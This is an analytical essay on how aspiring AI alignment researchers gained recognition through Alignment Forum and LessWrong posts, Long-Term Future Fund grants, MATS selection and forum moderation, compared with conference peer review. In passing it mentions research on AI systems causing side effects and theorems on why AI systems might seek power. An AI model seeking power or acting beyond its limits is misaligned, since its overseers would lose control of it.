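Shah had considered a version of this worry, that readers might all come to believe something because it had been in the newsletter and then take one another's belief as further evidence. He did not think the risk was large, because each issue contained too much for one idea to dominate, and his repeated criticism of an older view of AI risk associated with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had not made that view disappear. This is some evidence that researchers thought for themselves about large questions. It is weaker evidence that they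 judged for themselves which of two unknown authors deserved attention, because few readers would have had their own view on that.

Most sciences eventually correct such mistakes because experiments fail or devices don't work. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that alignment has much weaker protection. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to test their theories about it, so they study substitutes such as honesty tests and weaker models, and then have to judge how well the results apply to the dangerous system. They write that at any given time, most alignment research could be correct or most of it could be wrong, and the field might be unable to tell which. They are mainly concerned with research done by AI systems, but the argument applies equally to people judging one another's posts.

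Recognition by established researchers is least circular where work has passed tests that don't depend on anyone's reputation. Strangers could run the logit lens on new models, for example, and find that it failed on some. Researchers could also record in advance which methods they expect to work, so that others can later compare established researchers' predictions with newcomers'. For theory, a computer-checked proof can establish that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to judge whether those assumptions fit any AI system somebody might build.

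Researchers in neighbouring fields could give more independent opinions, but they seldom look at AI safety work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared their sample of safety papers with 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and had a language model rate how much each paper engaged with the other field. The model classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged.

The most direct test of whether replies track quality would compare posts that members answered with posts they didn't. Researchers could draw a random sample of alignment posts from 2019 to 2021, half with a detailed reply from a member and half without. They would then remove the names and comments and ask qualified researchers who had never used the forum to rate the posts. If the answered posts did clearly better, that would mean members had been good at finding quality. If the two groups did about equally well, it would mean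 the replies had mostly gone to people members already knew or subjects they already liked. The hardest part may be finding raters who can follow the arguments but have never used the forum.

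## From forum posts to grants and research jobs

Independent researchers have no employer, so they need a funder willing to back one person's work. Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, considered the Long-Term Future Fund the best one for alignment. The fund pays for work on catastrophic risks and other matters affecting the distant future. From 2019, its managers published their reasons for many grants, and some of these explanations discuss applicants' online posts.

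In the EA Forum thread *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a manager wrote that the managers entered votes and suggested amounts in a shared spreadsheet, and that any of them could veto a grant. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* report, whoever was most excited about a grant usually wrote the explanation. The published reasons are therefore mostly those of the applicant's strongest supporter, and the other managers may have had different ones.

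### What the grantmakers relied on

In spring 2019, the fund gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, a third-year doctoral student working on how to stop AI systems from causing side effects. Habryka, who developed the Alignment Forum and was one of the fund's managers, explained the grant. He admired Turner for reviewing mathematics textbooks on LessWrong, asking readers for feedback early and quickly reaching new results. But he thought this line of research "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the central problems. He would have recommended a smaller grant or none if researchers he trusted had not been excited about the work.

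Replies on the forum played a more direct part in John Wentworth's first grant, $30,000 in November 2019. Habryka (2019) wrote that Wentworth had received "substantive engagement and positive comments from several top researchers" on the Alignment Forum, and called this one of the main reasons for the grant. Wentworth also had strong testimonials from alignment researchers, but some of them may also have written the forum comments, in which case the two were not really separate evidence.

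Wentworth's case was unusual even in that round. The fund made five grants to individuals for AI research, and only the explanation of Wentworth's mentions forum posts. For the other four, Habryka cited testimonials, referrals and, in one case, drafts that the applicant had shared privately.

By 2021 Wentworth's posts counted for more on their own. Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher serving as a guest manager, explained a second grant of $35,000 in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report. He had read many of the posts, and he would have supported Wentworth even if the new project had not appealed to him, because he thought that researchers with a good record deserved "a sort of tenure". Four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score. Hubinger still mentioned that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski thought highly of Wentworth's work. In 2019 both had been among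 the eight people who could promote outsiders' posts to the forum.

Adam Shimi got $60,000 in the same round, and posts counted for more than peer-reviewed papers in that decision. Shimi had a doctorate in distributed computing and some conference papers with a total of six citations. Adam Gleave, the manager who wrote the explanation, did not know the field well enough to judge the papers. He relied mainly on Shimi's more recent writing about AI, and particularly liked a literature review on what it means for a system to pursue goals. Hubinger, who was mentoring Shimi, stayed out of the decision.

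Habryka also valued public discussion for its own sake. He wrote that he probably would not have recommended a grant to David Manheim, a policy researcher with a doctorate, without Manheim's record of arguing in public. He added that he would hesitate to recommend another if Manheim stopped. But a posting record was not essential, at least for a small grant. In 2021 the fund gave $2,491 to Marc-Everin Carauleanu, whom none of the managers knew, because Hubinger liked the project and had been impressed by Carauleanu in conversation.

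None of these explanations mentions karma or Alignment Forum membership. The managers could read the posts themselves or ask somebody who had, so they had little use for a score. Karma may still have influenced which posts they came across.

Private acquaintance often mattered more than forum posts. After the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2019 round, a commenter in the *Could the Fund managers explain* thread pointed out that most people with recent grants for independent AI safety research had little or no online presence. Turner and Manheim were the only exceptions the commenter knew of. A manager replied that people who discussed alignment online were the most exciting applicants, but that few of them had applied. Another manager, Alex Zhu, had found some of the grantees by networking. In the fund's April report, Zhu's personal reason for each of three $30,000 grants was that he learned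 a lot about AI safety every time he talked to the recipient. One participant in the thread thought that people met at private research retreats or at places like MIRI were better on average than those who posted on LessWrong.

### Turner, Wentworth and Byrnes

Wentworth and Turner both posted alignment work before anyone funded it, and so did Steven Byrnes, a physicist.

| | Alex Turner | John Wentworth | Steven Byrnes |
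|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Doctoral student in computer science | Data scientist without a graduate degree | Physicist in industry with a doctorate from Berkeley |
| Early recognition | A critical comment from Abram Demski, then a prize | Interest from MIRI researchers and comments from "top researchers" | A reader named him among five people worth funding |
| First grant | $30,000 in spring 2019 | $30,000 in November 2019 | A year's full-time funding, some months after he began looking in June 2020 |
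| Later position | Postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), 2022 | Independent researcher earning about $90,000 a year by 2021 | Research fellow at the Astera Institute |

Turner was working on computational chemistry when he took up alignment in his spare time. His first idea, "whitelisting", was to let an AI system make only approved kinds of change to its surroundings. He spent 5 to 10 hours a week thinking about it, developing it for an internship application to CHAI and reusing it as a statistics project. Demski commented that the idea's worst flaw seemed to be "clinginess", meaning the system would also try to stop everyone else from changing things. Turner found a way around this and wrote a second post about it.

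Turner told this story in the comments on *Announcement* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, January 2019), which gave the results of the AI Alignment Prize. He shared first place in that round and received $7,500 for a method that penalises an AI system for changing how well it could achieve other goals. CHAI (2019) announced that its "former intern" had won. To take the internship, he had needed a new adviser who would let him work on AI safety, and he had been ready to risk expulsion for it. The Long-Term Future Fund gave him three grants of $30,000 between 2019 and 2021. By the time he finished his doctorate, two of his papers had been spotlights at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so CHAI could judge him on much more than forum posts when it hired him as a postdoctoral researcher.

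Turner came to share Habryka's doubts about the research. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner (2022) called his prize-winning method "pointless for AGI alignment", meaning the alignment of systems with human-level abilities across the board, and wished he had dropped the subject much earlier. Another researcher who had worked on side effects agreed that the method had little direct use, but defended Turner's later theorems on why AI systems might seek power. This researcher often sent the theorems to people at DeepMind, for whom a formal conference paper was a much better reference than older informal arguments.

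The experts who endorsed Turner's early work therefore seem to have been too hopeful about the method, though they may still have been right about Turner himself. By 2021, Habryka had heard from several researchers who found Turner's work valuable, and he thought Turner had helped other promising people get started.

Seeking recognition also had drawbacks for Turner. He felt insecure about his credentials and decided to become respected first, since other people's feedback seemed a better guide than his own taste. He worried about upvotes and harsh criticism in the comments. When a well-known person wrote something confusing, he assumed he had misread it. He later thought these habits had made him slow to back ideas he could not yet defend.

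Wentworth had the fewest formal credentials of the three and depended most on the forum. He had already written on LessWrong when he left his job in late 2018, and he tried several things before settling on alignment. He attended the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, where he proposed research directions that excited MIRI researchers. His undergraduate courses had covered about as much as a doctoral programme, and people in the field seem to have cared less about a degree than about what it teaches. One commenter on Wentworth's guide joked that dropping out of a doctorate was among the field's most widely recognised credentials, because it proved technical training and initiative.

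The guide includes Wentworth's summary of how Habryka thought about applications. An applicant could write a proposal that showed a real understanding of the alignment problem and a serious plan, but few managed this. The others needed either a reference from someone the managers trusted or public writing that showed the same understanding. Wentworth expected newcomers to rely mainly on public writing, which would also help them meet potential references. He warned that experienced researchers ignored most posts they didn't find promising, and advised authors to message these researchers for feedback.

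Byrnes started alignment as a hobby around March 2019, hoping at most to write useful comments on other people's posts. He gave an introductory talk, blogged about some original ideas that turned out to be bad, then blogged about better ones for about a year before applying to the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund turned him down but told him what was missing. Somebody passed his application on, and a few months later another source made him an offer. In his announcement on LessWrong, Byrnes thanked the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one chosen at random decides where it goes. One reader replied that they had occasionally plotted how to help Byrnes do this.

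Byrnes has since said on Manifund, a funding website, that he could not have entered the field without LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He was supporting an appeal for donations to the team that runs them, but he had himself given that team $3,250 the year before. He values the comments on his posts most, and each time he has considered writing up his safety ideas for a journal, he has decided against it. According to the Foresight Institute's *Steven Byrnes*, he had worked as a physicist in academia and industry, so his funders could also see his earlier research experience.

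All three men could do alignment research for about a year or more before they got a grant. Byrnes had a job, and Turner had a teaching assistantship. Wentworth had neither for about a year, between leaving his job and receiving money from the fund. Someone who needed an income from alignment research immediately could not have followed any of these paths.

### The missing denominator

The careers of Turner, Wentworth and Byrnes cannot show how often posting leads to paid research. If they were the only ones to succeed out of 30 people who posted as seriously, the success rate was one in ten, but if there were 1,000 such people, it was three in a thousand. People who post for a year without getting a grant or research job rarely write a retrospective, and a funder's list of grants leaves out everyone it refused. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* describes applications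 that the managers narrowly accepted or rejected, but in fictionalised form, which protects the applicants' privacy but prevents readers from looking up what they had posted.

Several hundred people had written on the forum by 2021, but that count does not show how often posting leads to a grant or research job. Many of them already had research jobs, and the count leaves out people whose LessWrong posts nobody promoted to the forum. In LessWrong's annual review, one user reviewing Wentworth's guide wanted to hear from somebody who had started independent research because of it.

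In the EA Forum thread about the August 2019 grants, a commenter was asked whom they would most like to fund and named five people who wrote interesting posts and comments about AI safety on LessWrong: Wentworth, Byrnes, Hubinger and two others. This is a small but useful test because the commenter named them before their careers were known. Hubinger was already working at OpenAI. At least two of the other four, Wentworth and Byrnes, had full-time funding within about two years. With only four people, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 7% to 93%. The commenter had also picked people who already stood out, so even an exact rate would be a poor guide to an ordinary poster's chances.

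The success rate for the AI Alignment Prize can be calculated, since Mowshowitz and Slepnev received ten entries in the fourth round and awarded four prizes. But two of the winners, Demski and Garrabrant, were established researchers who had entered together. Participation had also fallen since the first round, by about 30 entries according to one commenter. Some people in the discussion had felt they could not compete with professionals, and one said the prize rewarded work that would have happened anyway.

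Success also depended on how much money funders had. In the comments under his guide, Wentworth described a conversation in which he and Hubinger expected to rank grant applications very differently but to agree on which ones deserved any money, because funders could then pay for any project with a plausible case behind it. By the time of *The grant decision boundary*, the Long-Term Future Fund was asking donors for more money to support projects of similar or slightly lower quality than the ones it had barely managed to fund. A posting record that had earned a grant in 2021 might no longer have been enough.

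Even a reliable success rate would not show that posting helped. That would require comparing people who posted with similar people who did not. Turner might have got a research job through his doctorate and internship even without posting, and Byrnes was already a trained scientist. The comparison needs a list of applicants made before anyone knew who would succeed, and training programmes now have such lists.

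### How MATS selects researchers

MATS is a fellowship that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort (MATS, 2026), and a cohort has about 120 places (MATS, *Stream–applicant matching*), which gives an acceptance rate of between 5% and 6%. In December 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reported that applications had grown roughly twentyfold in three years.

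With a few additions, these records would allow a first estimate of how much posting helps applicants. Suppose that 220 of the 2,200 applicants had posted alignment research, and that MATS accepted 22 of them, along with 99 of the other 1,980. The acceptance rates would be 10% and 5%, a difference of about 2.4 times its standard error, which chance alone would be unlikely to explain. But the applicants who posted might also have been better programmers or had stronger references. MATS could check this by comparing applicants with similar papers, test results and references. It has already gathered five cohorts of application data, mentors' evaluations and alumni publications.

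MATS tells applicants that the strongest candidates have a clear commitment to its mission, credible references, and either a research record or relevant skills. In the general application for the round that closed on 6 September 2026, MATS asked for the applicant's background, short written answers and contact details for two references. It did not ask separately for forum posts, though applicants could presumably mention them under their background. Those who advanced in the empirical track then took standardised tests of research taste and technical skill before applying to particular mentors. According to MATS, applicants in the previous round could also face work tests and interviews, depending on the mentor.

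These tests measure some of what a grantmaker in 2019 had to infer from posts. They are also fairer to outsiders, since someone can do well in a coding test without knowing any member of the Alignment Forum. Until 2026 each research group at MATS reviewed its own applicants, so a mentor who read the forum might have recognised a name. Central review has probably reduced that advantage, although mentors still look at the candidates who pass it.

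MATS also provides much of what Turner and Wentworth wanted from their first grants. For the 12-week summer programme, it offered a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and a mentor. It expected about three-quarters of fellows to continue for another 6 to 12 months. MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. This is far better evidence about outcomes than anyone has for forum posting, though MATS chooses people who were already likely to enter the field.

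A posting record probably still helps most in theoretical work, where a coding test reveals little and a few careful posts can show how someone thinks. It can also lead to references, as Wentworth advised in 2021. MATS asks for two, and an unknown applicant has to find people whose opinion MATS will trust. A useful exchange in the comments can start a relationship with such a person, even if no selector reads the original post.

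Being known also still helps in hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to consider someone he already knew. He would first have to vet an unfamiliar applicant, whom he described as "a random person from the internet". Researchers still publish on LessWrong, sometimes before anywhere else, so a newcomer who posts and comments there can become known to people like Altair before applying for a job.

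## Applicants and academics who were turned away

John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes found funding after posting for a year or more, but others struggled to get onto the Alignment Forum. The best-documented case is Peter Hase, who had more academic training than Wentworth and worked on a subject many alignment researchers considered promising. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, Hase described applying three times without getting an answer.

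### Peter Hase's three applications

Hase was a doctoral student researching interpretability. In August 2020 he began writing a review of recent papers in that field, and Owen Shen, a member of the forum, joined him. Hase applied for membership through the forum's website that year. When nobody answered, he applied again with details about his research and doctorate. Nobody answered that application either.

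Shen knew one of the moderators and contacted them in December on Hase's behalf. The moderator suggested publishing the review on LessWrong, from where the team could promote it. Hase and Shen declined, since Shen could post it on the forum directly. Hase also didn't want the review to appear only on LessWrong, which he thought of as a place for discussing rationality. Some time before April 2021 he applied a third time, explaining that he was writing with a member, and again got no reply.

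Shen contacted a moderator again the week before they published. Hase learned only then that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the team noticed them. He estimated that this was six months after his first application and four months after Shen's first message.

The review, which summarised 70 papers, was posted from Shen's account. The moderator had agreed to list Hase as a co-author and offered to promote any comments he made on the LessWrong copy. But Hase couldn't answer readers on the forum, so Shen replied to the comments there, fixed the typos and updated the text. A week or two later, Hase asked through Shen whether the review had changed the team's mind. The moderator said no, and predicted that Hase's posts would do just as well on LessWrong. Nobody turned out to be responsible for admitting members. The moderator didn't want to decide alone, was too busy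 to look into it for several weeks, and suggested trying somebody else. Hase then decided to write about it publicly.

### The administrator's reply

An administrator apologised and explained what had gone wrong. The forum had a chat button through which the team usually answered within a day, but Hase had never realised what it was. Shen had used it about three years earlier, then disabled it and forgotten about it. Shen had instead written on Facebook to Ben Pace, who was busy with other projects and treated the messages as a casual chat among friends. Hase couldn't answer comments on his own review because of a bug that let a post's main author reply but not its co-authors. The administrator promised to fix it that night.

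Hase thought his experience showed that an applicant needed a friend on the inside to get any answer, but the administrator thought the answers had been slow because he went through a friend. Both may have been right, since the official form produced no reply and Hase had no way of knowing that a better channel existed.

Other users reported similar problems. Visitors who had not logged in saw a comment box, but if they wrote something, pressed the button and logged in without being members, the box and their text disappeared. One participant had little sympathy because a post explaining the rules was always pinned to the front page, but a member who had read many posts on the forum had never noticed it. Another user pointed out that the forum was trying to gain acceptance from AI researchers, so a bad first impression would do harm no matter whose fault it was.

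Hase also asked whether his record qualified him for membership. The administrator said the team had considered this and decided it did not. The administrator called the review great but said Hase would need more papers closely related to alignment, or excellent references. The administrator also admitted to a possible blind spot about interpretability. Researchers in that field could publish in ordinary computer-science venues more easily than theorists could, so much of their work had appeared where the administrator did not see it. The administrator had recently come to think the field was more important, and thought that the team might change its policy and that they might later "feel really silly" about the decision.

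That makes the refusal weak evidence about Hase's ability. It partly reflected what the administrators happened to have read, and they had read least in a field where independent evidence of ability was easiest to find. Conference reviewers had already accepted some of Hase's work, so a funder would have learned more by checking his publications than by checking whether he was a member.

### The dispute over the word "closed"

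Hase wrote that the forum had effectively been closed to the public for more than six months. This puzzled the administrator, who thought the forum had done a lot to make the field's discussions public. Most academic discussion is private, and a stranger has almost no way to comment on a published paper. On LessWrong, anyone could comment on a forum post and expect a response.

Hase used the word differently. He cared about whether a person could take part directly, by posting and commenting where the discussion happened. He considered academic venues open in this sense because anyone could in theory get a paper accepted, attend the conference and talk to the other researchers. He had found it easier to get one of his safety papers into an AI conference and discuss it there than to get the review onto the forum.

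The administrator's comparison works for comments. Publishing a correction to a journal article can take months, if the journal prints it at all, but someone who found a mistake in a forum post could point it out the same afternoon. The comparison works less well for new research, where the alternative was submitting a paper. Conference reviewers also reject many submissions, but they have to decide on each one and tell the author, and in 2020 nobody at the forum had to do either.

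The administrator, who was not an academic, thought posting on LessWrong was much easier than getting into a conference and making connections there. A self-taught researcher without a supervisor or travel money could reach alignment researchers faster through LessWrong, but conferences were easier for a doctoral student who already knew how they worked and had to learn LessWrong's customs.

Rohin Shah suggested dropping the word "closed" and asking two separate questions: who can read the discussion, and who can write in it. He thought the forum had made alignment research much easier to read than most academic discussion. After reading the thread, he also thought it was easier to write for than academic venues, provided that posting on LessWrong counted as submitting to the forum. He had not seen it that way before because he had not realised that anyone deliberately chose which LessWrong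 posts to promote, even though he was one of the few people who could promote them. Outsiders could hardly have been expected to see posting on LessWrong as a way of submitting work.

Shah's more favourable view also depended on moderators looking at what outsiders posted, and their promotions had been haphazard in 2019.

Shah explained that academics would still see the forum as more closed than conferences and journals, which accept submissions from anybody. The forum's defenders could answer that it was more like the conversations between researchers at a conference, which are usually private, and that even anonymous peer review favours people who know a field's unwritten rules. Shah agreed with both points but doubted that they would persuade many academics. The comparison with private conversations also did not fit Hase's case, since his review was close to a survey article that a journal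 might publish.

After reading more of the thread, the designer who had defended opaque membership standards was "fairly swayed" that the forum should be more open in Hase's sense, but didn't know how to do this without creating too much work. Hase had suggested separate channels for members and newcomers, with members choosing what moved from the newcomers' channel to their own. The administrator doubted that the team had enough people to run the forum more independently of LessWrong.

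### A newcomer without a research record

Another newcomer wanted feedback from LessWrong's readers on an idea for measuring whether an AI system was aligned. They contacted the team through the chat button and exchanged private messages with a moderator. They added detail after being told that the post was too simple, then simplified it after being told that it was too complex. The moderator then declined to read it closely enough to make a decision, and did not expect to approve any version of it as a first post. The newcomer emailed the team, got no answer, and posted in an open discussion thread, which led to a ban. They blamed an echo chamber and asked how many others the moderators had rejected in the same way.

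The moderators seem not to have discussed the case publicly, so their side is known only from the messages the newcomer quoted. A later reader of the rejected post found its ideas scattered and its argument very hard to follow. The newcomer thanked this reader for the feedback and agreed that parts of the post needed reordering or cutting. The newcomer had guessed that the moderators wanted a simpler post on another subject first, but did not want to write something "random" just to unlock an account.

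The moderators were probably right not to publish the post, though they could have given their decision much sooner. Hase's case was different because the administrator thought his review was great. But he had heard as little back through the official form as an applicant with nothing to offer would have.

### Three barriers

Hase and the newcomer ran into three barriers: the standard itself, not knowing what the standard was, and having to enter through a site about rationality.

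| Barrier | Hase | The newcomer | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard | The team wanted more relevant papers or excellent references | A moderator did not expect to approve any version of the post | Judges who know more fields, or a lower bar |
| Not knowing the standard | Learned the main route to membership after about six months | Got feedback that seemed contradictory | Published examples, and a reason for each decision |
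| Entering through a rationality site | Did not want the review to appear only on LessWrong | None, since this person wanted LessWrong's readers | A separate place to submit work |

Hase told the administrator that it was fine for the bar to be as high as it was. But he wanted the team to publish acceptance rates or examples of good enough records, partly so that membership based so heavily on trust would not look like "an old boys' club". A high standard can be justified, but keeping this one vague did not make the forum any better. It probably wasted the time of people who could not have qualified and put off some who could.

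Having to enter through LessWrong put off academics in particular. Hase expected other researchers to react badly if they learned that the only way to join an AI safety forum was to post on a rationality site and hope that someone noticed. He also worried that LessWrong's association with Scott Alexander, a blogger who had recently been in a public dispute with *The New York Times*, could draw AI safety into politics. The administrator agreed that the association carried some risk. The founders had discussed it more than most other issues and decided that the benefits outweighed it. Those benefits went mostly to people who already read LessWrong, and the arrangement mainly disadvantaged people who did not want to be seen there.

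In August 2021 the team introduced a review queue and promised at least a sentence of explanation for every rejection, which lowered the second barrier. The queue did less to lower the third, because everything submitted to the forum still appeared on LessWrong.

### Stricter rules for newcomers from 2023

In early 2023 LessWrong attracted many new users who wanted to talk about AI but had less interest in the site's standards of argument. In April, *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, by Arnold, announced stricter moderation, especially for new users, whose comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them. The team listed the effect on the Alignment Forum among its unsettled questions. Since outsiders reached the forum through LessWrong, the stricter rules also made the forum harder to reach.

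Ruby, another moderator, explained the reasoning in *LW moderation* (2023). He graded contributions from 0 (spam) to 7 (work by the very top researchers). Moderators had been letting in anything at level 2 or above, which was reasonably well written or at least earnest, and then voting down what they thought was bad. Ruby now wanted a minimum between 2.5 and 4. A level 3 post does not seem badly wrong or confused, and a level 4 post goes beyond introductory questions. He wanted the minimum to rise further if more newcomers arrived.

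Ruby compared moderation to a classifier that sorts posts into good and bad. At a given level of skill, a moderator can reject fewer good posts only by accepting more bad ones. Suppose one in five newcomers' posts is good, a lenient moderator accepts 90% of the good posts and 40% of the bad ones, and a strict moderator accepts 60% and 10%. With ten submissions a week, the lenient moderator lets in about three bad posts, which readers can easily ignore. With 100 submissions, the lenient moderator lets in 32 bad posts and turns away 2 good ones, while the strict moderator lets in only 8 bad posts but turns away 8 good ones.

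In this example, an author's chance of having a good post rejected rises from 10% to 40% only because many other people have joined the site. A rejection is also weaker evidence about the author, because 10% of the posts the strict moderator rejects are good, compared with 4% for the lenient one. Ruby openly accepted this drawback. He expected to make mistakes, and wrote that other people had already caught some of them.

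*[New] Rejected Content Section* describes a public log that the team built so that outsiders could check these decisions. The log shows first posts and comments that moderators have rejected, usually with a reason. An author who disagrees can message the team, raise the decision in the monthly open thread, or write a post about moderation in general. Before the log was built, a moderator had argued that even a less open arrangement would be far more transparent than a university or a journal. The comparison is fair, since few journals publish what they reject. A drawback for authors is that strangers can read their failed first attempts. But one fairly new user, whose early posts drew downvotes and criticism, would have preferred a clear rejection to a "death by a thousand cuts".

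The log lowered the second barrier by showing newcomers how good a submission had to be, but the standard reasons for rejection raised the third barrier. These reasons include failing to build on earlier discussions that LessWrong's readers know, missing basic habits of rationality such as making predictions and expressing uncertainty in numbers, and copying a post from elsewhere without adapting it to the site. An academic's paper could be sound and still be rejected for any of them. One rejection notice advises authors to submit something short that makes their strongest argument, and acknowledges that this is quite different from common academic norms.

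The moderators also expected more preparation from people writing about AI. One of them told authors whose posts fell short to read for about 16 hours, think hard about one unanswered question for about four, and write up the result. This moderator was happy to filter out people who seemed confused and were unwilling to put in 20 hours of work. That isn't much to ask of someone who hopes to do research, but the requirement might surprise a machine-learning professor.

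Portia, a commenter who was also in academia, objected that a high bar would drive away the many newcomers who had not done LessWrong's background reading but knew other relevant things. The reading was also very long, scattered over many posts and sometimes out of date. Portia complained that LessWrong users themselves reinvented existing concepts and proposed solutions that a journal would reject as infeasible. A moderator answered that explaining the basics is practical only while regulars far outnumber newcomers. Portia later apologised for the tone, but found it jarring that academics and LessWrong users each called the other's barriers elitist and their own necessary to protect quality.

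The quarrel was also about interpretability, Hase's own field. Two years after Hase's complaint, one user thought it odd to expect people to read the Sequences before posting interpretability research on the Alignment Forum. A LessWrong moderator replied that they had never meant the forum to hold all alignment discussion. The moderator preferred interpretability work by people who had read the Sequences, because the subject required a good understanding of probability, causality and the philosophy of science. Researchers could have learned these elsewhere, but the moderator did not think standard scientific training covered them.

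The moderators also considered limiting new users to one comment a day and one post a week until they got some upvotes. A commenter pointed out that someone whose first post attracted 20 comments could answer only one a day, much as Hase had been unable to answer readers of his review. Others suggested exempting authors' replies on their own posts, and a moderator agreed that this probably made sense.

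One commenter proposed testing any such limit on past users. The team would take people who had joined in the previous three or four years and become good contributors, apply the rule to their first comments, and abandon it if it would have blocked more than a very few of them. Moderators could test the new standard for first posts the same way, by judging old first posts without knowing who wrote them. The results would give a rough idea of how many capable outsiders the site was losing, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

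### Rules on AI-written posts

Language models then made it easy for anyone to produce a long essay that looked like research. LessWrong adopted its first policy on AI-written text on 24 March 2025, according to *LLM acceptable use policy* on Gwern's website. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* told authors to vouch for everything they posted, to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant, and to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. An added note bars first-time writers from using any AI-written text.

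*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* replaced most of these rules in March 2026. The team admitted that the old policy had amounted to a ban, which it had enforced "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users". Authors must now put any text that a model wrote or substantially revised in a labelled block, but they may still use models for research and light editing. The team's main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony, so a reader who asks why the author is so confident of a claim should not find that a model added it and the author does not believe it.

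The site's software automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector. The new policy extended this to established users and announced a lower threshold. In principle everyone now faces the same rule, but established users can more easily dispute how the team applies it. Neel Nanda dictates his posts, has a model turn the recording into a draft, and then edits the result. He thought the new wording would require him to label several popular posts as AI-written. Moderators found that the posts scored zero on the detector and told him they were fine. They also offered to check doubtful posts before publication if authors asked. A newcomer could ask too, but would first have to know about the offer, just as Hase would have had to know about the chat button.

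Moderators have reasons to trust new users less. One said that people were surprisingly bad at judging whether AI-assisted text still expressed their own views, and that users with high karma made this mistake too, though less often. In another discussion, a participant would trust people to write with AI if they had written several posts with more than 100 karma, or clearly could. Karma would then qualify people to use a tool that first-time writers are not allowed to use at all.

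Borderline posts by popular authors create another problem, because people whose posts are rejected may cite them as precedents. A moderator commented under one highly upvoted post that it was on the edge of what the policy allowed. The moderator expected people with rejected posts to point to it, and wanted to be able to tell them that it had been a borderline case from the start.

In *A letter to the Editor*, a new member who supported LessWrong's ban on wholly AI-written posts was surprised by how many rejections in the public log cited AI writing. The team does not seem to have published totals. While arguing about the policy, a moderator listed 12 of the posts rejected in the previous 12 hours and said that about a dozen obviously AI-written posts arrived each day. At that rate, LessWrong would reject about 4,400 posts a year for this reason alone, close to the 4,826 it published in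 2024. The moderator spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting them, roughly a minute each, because reading them all properly would take hours.

Nobody has published how many human newcomers submit posts, so this does not give their acceptance rate. It also does not show how many of the rejected posts contained a good idea. An author who wants to publish AI-assisted alignment research complained that the rules set two tests where one should be enough. The research has to be good, and the author then has to convince people to read it even though a model wrote it. People who can pass the first test may not be able to pass the second, and the community may not already know them. A moderator answered by asking the author to look through the rejected posts and say whether LessWrong would be better with unlabelled AI text.

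## Forum standing compared with academic peer review

An author whose work the Alignment Forum ignored could still submit it to an academic conference or journal. Many AI safety researchers never submitted to either, and some academics think the field has suffered because insiders mostly check one another's work. The forum's defenders reply that peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a conference or journal accepts it, is slow and often arbitrary. Organisers of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS have twice measured how arbitrary it is.

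### What each system offers an author

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, who chaired NeurIPS in 2021, describe how it worked that year in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The conference received 9,122 papers and accepted about a quarter of them. The table compares NeurIPS with the Alignment Forum under the rules of August 2021.

| | NeurIPS | Alignment Forum |
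|---|---|---|
| Speed | Four months from deadline to decision | Immediate for members, up to three days for others |
| Authors' names | Hidden from reviewers | Visible, though some authors use pseudonyms |
| Judges' names | Hidden from authors | Visible for comments, hidden for votes |
| Required qualifications | None to submit, but organisers choose the reviewers | None to submit, but only invited members can skip review |
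| Attention to detail | At least three reviews for almost every paper | Anything from no comments to a long technical exchange |
| What the public sees | Accepted papers with their reviews | The post and its comments from the first day |
| Recourse | Authors answer reviews before the decision | A sentence of explanation, and the post stays on LessWrong |

Speed is the forum's clearest advantage. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. In a discussion of *Publish or Perish*, a post about academic publishing, a former neuroscientist who had moved to LessWrong wrote that ideas are exchanged much more slowly when people wait for reviewers instead of getting comments, and that the exchange on a forum is also public.

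Conferences protect unknown authors more than forums do. NeurIPS reviewers are not supposed to know whether a paper comes from a famous laboratory or a student working alone, while forum readers see the author's name first. Many authors weaken this protection by putting their papers online before review. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter.

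A conference also guarantees an author some attention. *An Alignment Journal*, which sets out plans for a new journal, reports that only the most popular work on the forum reliably gets deep expert review. But conference reviews are not always careful. Transformer describes reviewing in computer science as obligatory, hard and unpaid, and reports that overworked academics increasingly leave it to ChatGPT. The practice became common enough for ICML, another major conference, to condemn it in its ethics rules.

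After a rejection, an academic can try another venue. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, searched for the 1,264 papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that at least 427, about a third, had appeared in other venues. Someone the Alignment Forum rejected could still reach readers on LessWrong but had no second alignment forum to apply to.

### Why safety researchers did not publish

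David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, had often urged safety researchers outside universities and the large AI companies to publish in machine-learning venues. *Publish or Perish* (Krueger, 2023) condenses several of these conversations into one. The researchers said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, they were too busy, and nobody wanted to do it. Krueger answered that they were failing to reach strangers with valuable expertise, at a time when more machine-learning researchers were starting to take the risks seriously. He concluded that funders might have to require grantees to produce work that outsiders could read and assess.

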